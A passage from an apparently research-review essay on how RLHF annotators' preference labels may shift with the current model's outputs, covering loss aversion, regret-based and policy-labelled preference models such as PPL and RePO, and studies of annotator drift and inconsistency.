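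The standard doesn't cancel because it determines which differences count double. When the model is usually accurate, a point of accuracy counts as much as two points of brevity, and the reverse is true when the model is usually brief. If advantages and shortfalls counted equally, A and B would tie under either model. They would also tie if the annotator added up the two criteria before comparing the total with the standard, which would bring back the single scale. So the main question is the psychological one of whether people compare a response with their expectations as a whole or feature by feature.

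A change in the model would not always flip a label, even for an annotator who judges responses feature by feature. Suppose the model goes from being worse than both responses on both criteria to being better than both. Every difference between the responses counts once before the change and twice after it, so the preferred response's lead doubles and the label stays the same. The label can flip only if the standard rises on one criterion before, or without, the other. A round of training could cause this by making answers more thorough but longer, or safer but less helpful.

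Shopping data provide some evidence that this happens in real comparisons. *Reference Dependence Loss Aversion and Brand Choice* fits a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, to supermarket scanner data. A version with reference points for several product attributes predicted purchases better than the standard version, and its coefficients showed significant loss aversion. But the effect may well be weaker in labelling, because a shopper has to pay for the product and use it, whereas an annotator gives up nothing by choosing a wordy answer.

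Loss aversion also has critics. *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, by Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, reviews evidence that people are sometimes more sensitive to gains than to losses, that they may use reference points other than the status quo, and that they may use several at once. Each of these would matter here. If advantages, rather than shortfalls, counted double, B would lead by 2 under the accurate, wordy model, and A would lead by 2 under the brief, careless one. If annotators measured responses against their written guidelines, the reference point would not move with the policy.

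An annotator whose label flips in this way isn't necessarily confused. Blow and Crawford note that reference-dependent preferences are compatible with a complete and consistent ranking of changes from the reference point. For any one policy version, each response in the example has a single value, so the annotator's choices within that round fit a single set of scores. Developers would find a contradiction only when they combined labels from different rounds.

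### Watching for the usual faults

Annotators might also respond to a model's habits by caring more about whatever the current model tends to get wrong. Someone who has read hundreds of long-winded answers, for example, could become alert to long-windedness and give extra weight to brevity, without measuring each response against a typical one.

For A and B, this habit has the opposite effect to loss aversion. If the model is accurate but wordy, brevity counts double, so B wins by 7 (1 + 6) to 5 (3 + 2). If the model is brief but careless, accuracy counts double, and A wins by 7 to 5.

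| Current model | Shortfalls count double | The usual fault counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but wordy | A leads by 2 | B leads by 2 |
| Brief but careless | B leads by 2 | A leads by 2 |

Loss-averse annotators favour the response that resembles what the model already does, so their labels would tend to reinforce its current trade-off. Annotators who watch for the model's usual faults would push it away from that trade-off. They might push it too far, then reverse their preferences once the opposite fault became common. An annotator could do both to some extent, and the two effects would then partly cancel.

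Whether a moving standard reverses the preference in the basil pair depends on the mechanism. The annotator preferred the long answer, which contains one piece of bad advice, in spring but not in autumn. Suppose the long answer scores 3 for detail and 1 for accuracy, and the short one scores 1 and 4. Suppose also that the typical spring answer is vague but not wrong (1 and 4), and the typical autumn answer is detailed and correct (3 and 4). A loss-averse annotator would prefer the short answer by 4 in spring and by 2 in autumn. The preference doesn't reverse, and it shifts toward the long answer when it should shift away, because once detail is routine, the short answer's lack of it counts as a shortfall. Doubling the weight of the criterion on which the model usually fails does reproduce the reversal. In spring the model is usually vague, so detail counts double and the long answer wins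 by 7 to 6. In autumn the model has no usual fault, so the criteria count equally and the short answer wins by 5 to 4.

It is tempting to describe all this as a change in attention, but attention in general is not enough to flip a label. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over the other are

η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in worth that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay (never less than zero) and η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. The β in this formula is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. Less attention moves the odds towards fifty-fifty but never past it. To get a reversal, either the default has to outweigh the difference, or the annotator has to pay unequal attention to separate criteria. With β and Δ both at 1, for instance, moving η from 0 to −2 cuts the better response's chance from 73%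 to 27%. A default that followed whatever style the current model had made familiar could therefore flip labels even on a single scale of quality.

Xing also analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. If a single set of scores explained the votes, then for any three options the log-odds of first over second, second over third and third over first would sum to zero. Xing found departures from zero larger than sampling noise would explain. The sum can differ from zero even when the majority preferences are in a consistent order, as in Xing's example of three responses, where it is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. In a more extreme case, the majority preferences form a cycle, which Raheja and Pochhi attribute to different attributes dominating in different comparisons. The Chatbot Arena result fits the idea that the weights people give to criteria are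 not fixed, although uneven attention to whole comparisons would also produce it. Even if the weights vary from one pair to another, the votes do not show that they also vary with what a current model usually does.

Xing proves that many combinations of worth, attention and default explain any set of choice rates equally well, so choice rates alone could not distinguish loss aversion from fault-watching. Researchers would also need to know what the annotators had recently read and which way their labels moved.

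### When each response has its own standard

The argument so far assumes that the annotator applies the same standard to both responses. That is reasonable when both come from the same policy version, as in the usual procedure, or when the annotator can't tell which model wrote which. But a pair might compare the newest checkpoint with an old one, or a well-known model with a small one, and the annotator might recognise them from an on-screen label or a characteristic style.

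Suppose the annotator expects more from the stronger model, and applies a standard of b₁ to y₁ and b₂ to y₂. The chance of preferring y₁ becomes

P = σ([u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)] − [b₁ − b₂])

When the annotator holds the two responses to different standards, the difference between the standards remains in the comparison. Suppose y₁ is worth 2 and y₂ is worth 1, but the annotator holds y₁ to a standard of 3 and y₂ to a standard of 1. Their scores are then −1 and 0, and the chance of choosing the better response falls from 73% to 27%. This can happen without loss aversion or a second criterion. The worse response becomes the more likely choice whenever the better response's standard is higher by more than the difference in worth. The equivalence that Rafailov and colleagues describe does not apply here, because it covers only an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt.

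A reward model could learn this handicap without any sign of a problem. Xing shows that if each response has its own fixed offset, Bradley–Terry scores can represent the choices perfectly, with the offset added to the worth. So if the stronger model has a recognisable style, the reward model could learn to score that style lower, as though it were a defect. Whether annotators hold a recognised model to a higher standard is an open question, and they could equally favour it for its reputation. Hiding the source and drawing both responses from the same policy version would prevent most of the problem in either case. But even with the source hidden, annotators could still change how they weigh accuracy against brevity after months of reading one model's answers.

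## Do labels on unfinished work depend on who will finish it?

When both responses are complete, a standard that the annotator subtracts from each one cancels out. With unfinished responses, only part of the policy's influence cancels. If an annotator judges two ways of continuing from the same point by their advantages, V^π drops out as before, which leaves

Q^π(s, a₁) − Q^π(s, a₂)

Q^π includes everything that happens after the action, when π takes over. The Q^π of half a proof or a mid-conversation reply can therefore depend heavily on who continues it.

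### Two openings of a proof

Suppose a model has to prove a theorem, and annotators compare two opening paragraphs. Opening A introduces a substitution that leads to a short proof if the writer knows how to use it. Opening B starts a long, routine check of separate cases. Neither contains a mistake. A weak early policy usually can't work out how to continue after the substitution. A strong later policy uses the substitution well but sometimes makes a mistake when checking the cases.

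| Policy that finishes the proof | Success after A | Success after B | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 60% | B |
| Strong | 90% | 70% | A |

An annotator who wants a correct proof and knows what the current policy can do should choose B early in training and A later. Suppose a correct proof is worth 5 and a failed one 0. Under the weak policy, A has an expected value of 1 and B has 3, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 12% chance of being preferred. Under the strong policy, A has an expected value of 4.5 and B has 3.5, so A's chance rises to 73%.

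The annotator wants a correct proof in both cases, and only the forecast changes. This is enough to explain the reversal without loss aversion, a second criterion or a separate standard for each response. The label flips because the policy improved much more at finishing A than at finishing B. An equal gain on both openings, such as 30 percentage points, would have left B the better choice.

Some automated labels on unfinished work depend on which model finishes it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes a common method, popularised by a system called Math-Shepherd, for labelling the steps of a mathematical solution. A model completes the solution from a given step, and the step's label reflects how often the completions are correct. The labels can therefore change when developers use a different model to complete the solutions. Human annotators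 are harder to predict, because they may imagine a different continuation or none at all.

### Three accounts of what annotators judge

Researchers have described the judgement in three ways. Each divides a fragment into steps, gives every step a score and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry model. For a step that takes action *a* in situation *s*, the scores are:

- **Partial return:** r(s, a), the reward that the step itself earns. The annotator ignores whatever comes later.
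- **Regret:** Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where the star means that the best possible policy takes over. The score is zero for a perfect step and negative for any other, and its size is the regret.
- **Regret under the policy that produced the text:** Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s). The annotator still measures the step against the best that anyone could do, but expects π to do the finishing.

Most RLHF research assumes that people judge fragments by their partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model because partial return ignores where a fragment starts and ends. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not yet been penalised, but most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

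Here is how the three accounts apply to the proof openings, if only a correct, complete proof earns a reward.

| Account | Worth of A and B, weak policy | Worth of A and B, strong policy | Preferred opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Neither |
| Regret | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | Neither |
| Regret under the current policy | 1 and 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 | B, then A |

The table leaves out V\*, which is 5 in every case and cancels. Regret produces a tie because a perfect mathematician could finish either proof. If long proofs carried a small penalty, regret would favour A, which leads to the shorter proof. This would hold at every stage of training because regret uses a fixed standard. The label depends on the policy only under the third account.

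Two complete answers to the same prompt have the same starting point and involve no chance, so regret and partial return still predict the same choices between them. If each answer counts as a single step, the third account also predicts those choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models involves single-step decisions, which effectively removes the differences between preference models.

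The proof openings are unfinished, and conversations involve chance, since nobody knows what the user will type next. Suppose an assistant guesses the meaning of an ambiguous question and happens to be right. The reply was excellent judged by partial return, but it may have been a mistake judged by regret, just as buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even for someone who wins.

### How people judged a delivery van

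Knox and colleagues tested the first two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin was worth $1, a roadblock cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives on a ten-by-ten map, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

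The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate each drive's partial return and regret and check which better predicted the choices.

| Model | Average loss on unseen choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The loss is the kind developers use to train reward models, and lower is better. Converted to probabilities, these figures mean that the regret model assigned a typical probability of about 57% to the choices people actually made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret predicts the choices better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

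A second analysis gives clearer evidence that people look ahead and don't just add up what the van earned on the way. Knox and colleagues took pairs of drives whose earnings differed by a fixed amount, either $1 or $2. In both groups, people tended to prefer the drive in which the van had improved its position more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

When the researchers trained reward functions on small subsets of the human preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With large subsets, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

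But the study does not show whose driving people had in mind, because both models in the comparison give a drive the same score whichever learner is driving. Participants did not follow one van through training, so they had little reason to predict how it would drive next. They had driven the route themselves, and they may have imagined the best route or the one they would have taken, neither of which would change with a learner's policy. To test the third account, researchers would have to show people the same two fragments and vary only what they know about who will finish them.

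### Instructions can change the account

The way people judge fragments seems to be open to influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar delivery game to test whether they could push people towards judging by partial return or by regret. In one experiment, 39 people saw each drive's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but showing either one moved choices towards the matching model (p < 0.01). Teaching people beforehand to calculate one of the two quantities also worked.

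The training carried over less well to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. People trained on partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but people trained on regret did not follow regret more closely. The researchers suspect that the regret training wore people out, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

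These results matter for language models because guidelines for labeling unfinished text may need to specify who will finish it, which guidelines for complete text rarely need to do. Annotators might be asked which opening a skilled mathematician would rather continue from, or which one gives the current model a better chance of success. The answer to the second question may change during training, while the answer to the first stays the same. If the guidelines don't specify who will finish the text, annotators may make different assumptions. If the wording changes between rounds, its effect on the labels could be mistaken for an effect of the new policy.

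### What the annotator believes about the finisher

The regret model assumes that annotators recognise the best course of action, but in difficult mathematics they may not. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong. A robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and a person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right, close to the treasure. The person therefore prefers a robot that heads left. A learning algorithm that interprets this preference using the real layout, as if the person knew it, will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

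Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the annotator's own forecast to the reward so far:

score = reward collected + V(end)

V(end) reflects what the annotator expects to happen afterward, even if that expectation is wrong. In chess, for example, people may prefer positions in which they have captured the opponent's queen because they expect to win from there. A learner that separates the two terms can infer that the person wants to win and values capturing the queen only as a means to that.

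Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if a reward function describes what the person wants from complete futures, and if the person prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Then, whenever a reward function and a forecast together fit all of the person's choices, that reward function ranks complete futures correctly. The imagined future may come from any policy, and the person's beliefs about it need not be accurate. Their result covers processes that go on forever and in which the starting point eventually stops mattering, so it would need some adaptation to apply to a single attempt at a proof.

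For the proof openings, the annotator's wish for a correct proof belongs in the reward, and their opinion of the model belongs in V. Only V changes between the weak policy and the strong one. A reward model that gives each opening a single score cannot separate the two. If it is trained on the early labels, it will score the list of cases as good in itself, even though the annotator chose that opening only because the model could not carry out the substitution.

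The label therefore depends on the annotator's beliefs about the policy rather than the policy's actual ability. An annotator who always imagines finishing the proof themselves will give the same label throughout training. One who still thinks the model is weak months after it has improved will keep choosing B. A fluent style can cause the opposite error by leading the annotator to trust a policy that cannot finish what it starts.

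### Replies in the middle of a conversation

The value of a clarifying question lies almost entirely in what comes next. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give the example of a user whose question includes the word "football". GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered. In standard labelling, annotators see the conversation so far and rank candidate next replies, so they have to guess what a clarifying question would lead to. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this makes annotators prefer a complete answer that presumes too much.

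They propose letting the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone labels the response. The user answers the clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. If a direct answer does equally well, it is preferred, so that the model does not learn to ask needless questions.

This makes the label depend on the model that gives the final answer. Suppose two users ask the same question about football, but one means soccer and the other means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies only the first user. If the model can answer correctly for both sports, a clarifying question satisfies both users and gets the preference label. If the model can answer correctly for only one sport, the clarifying question also satisfies only one user, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The same two replies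 therefore get opposite labels depending on whether the model can answer for both sports.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using factual questions with several annotated answers. The labels improved F1, a score that rewards finding all the expected answers without adding wrong ones, by 4–5% compared with standard labelling. Language models simulated the users and were given the answer each user was meant to be looking for. The experiment therefore shows that labels based on a real continuation can be useful for training, but it did not test whether human annotators imagine such a continuation when they cannot see one.

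The regret model leads to a more favourable interpretation of standard labelling. Knox and colleagues (2023) find it odd that developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems to maximise the score of the current reply, as though the rest of the conversation didn't matter. In other multi-step tasks, rewards add up over time, and a learner that maximises only the next reward will often do badly.

The procedure makes more sense if annotators judge replies by regret. The reward model would then be learning the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a direct answer earns a reward of 3 and ends the conversation, while a clarifying question earns 0 but allows an answer that earns 5. The direct answer has the higher immediate reward by 3. But V\* is 5, so the direct answer has an optimal advantage of −2 and the question has one of 0. A policy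 that picks the reply with the highest optimal advantage will ask the question without any further planning. Developers could keep the same code and interpret the scores differently.

This reading depends on annotators imagining the best continuation. If they expect the current model to follow its question with an answer worth only 2, they will prefer the direct answer by 1. The reward model then learns something closer to Q^π for that model. Choosing the reply with the highest Q^π still improves on π, but the scores become outdated as the model gets better at using the user's clarification. If Zhang and colleagues are right that annotators undervalue clarifying questions, annotators are not assuming the best continuation. That would fit partial return, or a low opinion of the current model, better than regret.

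### Policy-labeled preference learning

The third account comes from research on robots. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that the regret model treats every fragment as though the best policy had produced it. Real datasets often mix fragments from good and bad policies. When a fragment turns out badly, the learner has to determine whether the cause was a poor policy or bad luck.

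Cho and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, s₁ and s₂. In data from a poor policy, s₂ scores +10 and looks better than s₁, while in data from the best policy, s₁ scores +20 and looks better than s₂. A learner that is told which policy produced which data can infer that s₁ is better under the best policy. A learner that attributes all the data to the best policy treats the conflict as randomness in the environment and may wrongly conclude that s₂ is better. They call this a likelihood mismatch. The proof openings have the same structure, with B as the choice that suits the weaker policy.

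Their method, PPL, attaches the policy to each fragment and scores every step by Q^π − V\*. They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. One of the datasets combined behaviour from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, and used each fragment in only one comparison. Averaged over the six tasks, robots trained with PPL succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 40% for contrastive preference learning, which uses the optimal advantage and ignores the source of the data, and 58% for a method that first learns a reward function. PPL came first on three tasks and the reward-based method on the other three.

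The researchers also tried PPL without the policy information, treating each fragment as if it came from a policy that would always act that way. Performance dropped only slightly when all the data came from similar policies, but much more when the data was mixed. This is good evidence that knowing which policy produced a fragment can help a learner, but it isn't evidence about people, because a trained program supplied the preferences from its own estimate of each fragment's regret.

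### RePO and language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to text under the name RePO, for regret-based preference optimization. The best possible answer gives it a fixed benchmark, V\*, but the policy that wrote the text enters through Q^π. The score of a step can be rewritten as

Q^π(s, a) − V\*(s) = α · [log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) − D(π ‖ π\*)]

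Here π\* is the best policy once the penalty for drifting from the reference model is included, and α is the weight of that penalty. The first term has the same form as the score in DPO. The new term, D, adds up how far π is likely to depart from π\* in the steps that follow, with later steps counting for less. D would lower opening A's score a lot under the weak policy, which goes wrong after the substitution, and much less under the strong one. Training uses the current model in place of π\*.

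The original argument for PPL applies poorly to text. As the RePO paper acknowledges, the next state in written reasoning is just the old text with the new words added, so a learner cannot confuse a bad policy with bad luck in the environment. The paper relies instead on general psychology research on mental simulation and counterfactual thinking. That research supports the idea that annotators look ahead, but it doesn't establish that they picture the particular policy that wrote the text, as Q^π requires.

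The experiments compared RePO with DPO, KTO and other methods on two sizes of the Qwen3 model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers to general requests, and MATH consists of competition problems. RePO-det, in the last column, makes the same simplifying assumption as the restricted version of PPL, so it can be used without knowing which policy wrote a response.

| Benchmark and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO-det |
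|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beat DPO on all of these, often by a wide margin, but KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and, with the larger model, on all five mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO-det. They ended up training those two with a learning rate ten times higher than the other methods'.

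If RePO's advantage over DPO came from information about which policy wrote each response, RePO-det should do clearly worse than RePO. It trails by less than a point on Arena-Hard and is slightly ahead on MATH, but it trails by more on AlpacaEval 2 (1.7 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger). This information may therefore help a little with general requests, but most of the gain over DPO must come from something else in the method.

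None of the training preferences came from human annotators. For general requests, GPT-5-mini scored answers from four Qwen models, and the highest-scoring answer was labeled as preferred. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final answer was right. Both methods judge complete answers, so neither involves guessing how an unfinished answer would continue. A higher benchmark score after training on these labels shows that RePO's loss function is useful, but it can't show that annotators judge text the way the formula describes.

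RePO's formula is also an odd description of how people read complete answers. It adds up a score for every step, and each score includes what the policy was likely to write next. Two policies could produce the same answer, word for word, and the formula could still give one policy's answer a higher score because of what that policy might have written after the first few lines. Someone who has read the whole answer has no reason to care about that, since they can see what came next.

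One experiment did use unfinished text. The researchers took correct mathematical solutions, cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and labelled each shortened version as worse than the original. With the smaller model, adding these pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's barely changed (80.5 before and 80.3 after). The researchers conclude that RePO already favours finished work, while DPO has to learn to do so from examples, and they suggest that people share this preference. They may well be right, but these labels also came from a rule rather than from people. The rule also compared each solution only with a shortened version of itself, and the complete solution would win that comparison no matter who was going to finish the shortened one.

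## Do annotators' standards change with the outputs they see?

Researchers could test this directly by having one group of annotators compare answers from a weak model for a few weeks while another group compares answers from a strong one. Both groups would then label the same pairs under the same instructions, without knowing where the responses came from. A consistent difference between the groups' choices would show that the answers they had read earlier affected their labels, much as the virtual dog's past behaviour affected how people rated its next step.

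There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on language models, although it would be easy to miss a small or recent one. The closest studies keep the models or texts the same and test whether people's judgments of them change. Studies of how people write grading criteria are less direct, because they show that standards change but not that labels do. Evidence that people label the same pair inconsistently is weaker still, because people can be inconsistent whatever the current model is like.

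### Votes on models that stay the same

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It examines votes on pairs of frozen models and counts how often voters answer that both responses are bad. Eighteen of these models had enough votes to analyse, and for 17 the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly. The average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking only one of these 17 would have concluded that it was getting worse.

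For each model, the researchers then estimated each month's change from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, with a significant rise remaining for three models and a significant fall for one. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models. Adaptation would produce this pattern, because people who get used to better answers come to see higher quality as normal. But harder questions or a change in who votes would also affect every frozen model, so this result does not establish the cause of the shared drift.

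A vote that both responses are bad is also an absolute judgment, so such votes can become more common even if the stricter standard cancels out when people compare the two responses. The drift is similar enough across models to be consistent with a standard that cancels out in this way. It could still affect a preference dataset if the labelling form offers "both are bad" as an option, because annotators who choose it don't pick a winner.

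Judgements of a fixed item can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same people rated research ideas in two waves. AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the rating of a human-written idea included in both waves rose by 0.44 points. Relative to that control, the AI ideas' scores fell by about 0.15 points. Time or experience evidently raised the ratings, whereas growing expectations would have lowered them.

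### What else is on the screen

One immediate effect of context is the contrast effect, in which an item seems worse beside a strong alternative and better beside a weak one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect when professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, shown one to four at a time. The same system's translations appeared beside different alternatives on different screens, so the researchers could check whether those alternatives affected the system's score.

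A stronger translation on the same screen lowered the other translation's score by about half a point. The effect was consistent, but Zouhar and colleagues call its practical impact negligible. When a translator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 8 to 14 points on average. In a preference label, contrast would also make the better response look better and the worse one look worse, which would exaggerate the gap without reversing the choice.

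The number of translations people saw at once may have mattered more than the quality of the others. Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one thing at a time, from joint evaluation, in which they see the alternatives together. Here are the average scores for a human translator and two AI systems.

| Translations on the screen | Human translator | Command A | Claude 4 |
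|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

The human translator scored lower than both systems when people rated each translation alone, but higher than both when people saw three or four together. These gaps are small enough to be chance, though they could plausibly arise because a mistake in one translation helps people notice mistakes in another. Preference labelling always shows outputs together, whichever policy version is running, so the format cannot itself make labels change between rounds. However, results from single ratings may not apply to comparisons.

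All of this evidence comes from votes on chatbots, ratings of research ideas and scores for translations. The older experiments on reference points mostly involved money and consumer goods. The translation study is the best controlled, but it measured the effect of a neighbouring text on the same screen. It did not test the effect of reading one model's outputs for months.

### Criteria that people work out while grading

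In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's grading criteria change as they read a model's outputs. They observed nine practitioners, including software engineers and machine-learning scientists, building automatic checks on the work of a language model, GPT-3.5. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and to decide which criteria the checks should enforce.

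Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had ruled out hashtags, then noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was allowed.

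The proper-noun rule looks like a standard that depends on the model, since participants relaxed it to suit what GPT-3.5 usually did. But no comparison group read a better model's outputs, so the participants might have relaxed the rule anyway once they had thought about it properly. Shankar and colleagues expect replacing the model to cause further drift, but did not test this. Their participants were also free to decide what they wanted, while paid annotators usually receive written criteria. One participant marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. An annotator who does the same could hide a change of standard.

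*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected people's evaluation criteria before and after they saw model outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each received three prompts from one field, such as a request for weight-loss advice or for a hint on an algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes per prompt writing criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three language models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

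Experts added or revised about as many criteria after reading the answers as they had written at first, but the criteria covered different subjects. This table gives the average number per expert at each stage.

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Teachers, before | Teachers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
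| Encouragement | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Asking the user questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

None of the experts mentioned formatting until they had seen formatted answers. The later columns leave out criteria that the dietitians kept unchanged, so their lower figure for questions doesn't mean they had stopped caring about questions.

People added some criteria in response to faults in the answers. For example, a dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both. Other new criteria required features that the answers already had, such as a bulleted list of foods. These two reactions would push a model in opposite directions, as would fault-watching and loss aversion. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have been overfitting their criteria to the answers they saw.

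The study does not show how much of this would carry over to preference labels. Everyone working on a prompt read the same three answers, and the researchers had asked them to refine or add to their criteria, which encourages changes. Participants also did not choose between answers before and after revising their criteria, so a new criterion about bullet points may not have changed which answer they preferred.

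### Preferences that people construct on the spot

Behavioural scientists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling a settled view. This matters for policy dependence because an annotator who has just read hundreds of answers from one model has the patterns in those answers fresh in mind. The less settled the annotator's preferences are, the more those patterns can influence the labels.

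*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when an experimenter reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer that explained Lucifer's link to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

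Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. It suggests that the reasons annotators write down are a poor guide to why they chose a response. But the swap happened after the choice, and the explanation page showed only one response, so participants might have forgotten the wording or trusted the page over their memory. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, although even they missed most of the swaps. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment cannot show how often the same person would reverse a label or whether the current model would influence the reversal.

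Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, that many labels used in RLHF do not reflect genuine preferences. They point to older experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher numerical rating. They then looked for inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and some scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to constructed preferences. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, the cases don't show how common it is.

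In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The choice of annotators clearly affects the verdicts, but the filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. A person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict annotators instead of reliable ones.

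The annotators also rated prompts rather than choosing between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They would expect less stability in cases like the basil pair, where neither answer is clearly better.

### How often do people repeat a label?

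In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information, such as their interests or recent events, and the other did not. Ten participants relabelled 75 of the pairs three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

Annotators preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". It makes sense for stronger preferences to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. The overall figure of 68.0% also understates stability a little if anyone switched to "about the same", because the researchers counted that as a failure to repeat the preference. Even so, these annotators repeated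 their own preferences about as often as different people agree with each other in the RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues surveyed.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found much steadier judgements. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning, on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than a point.

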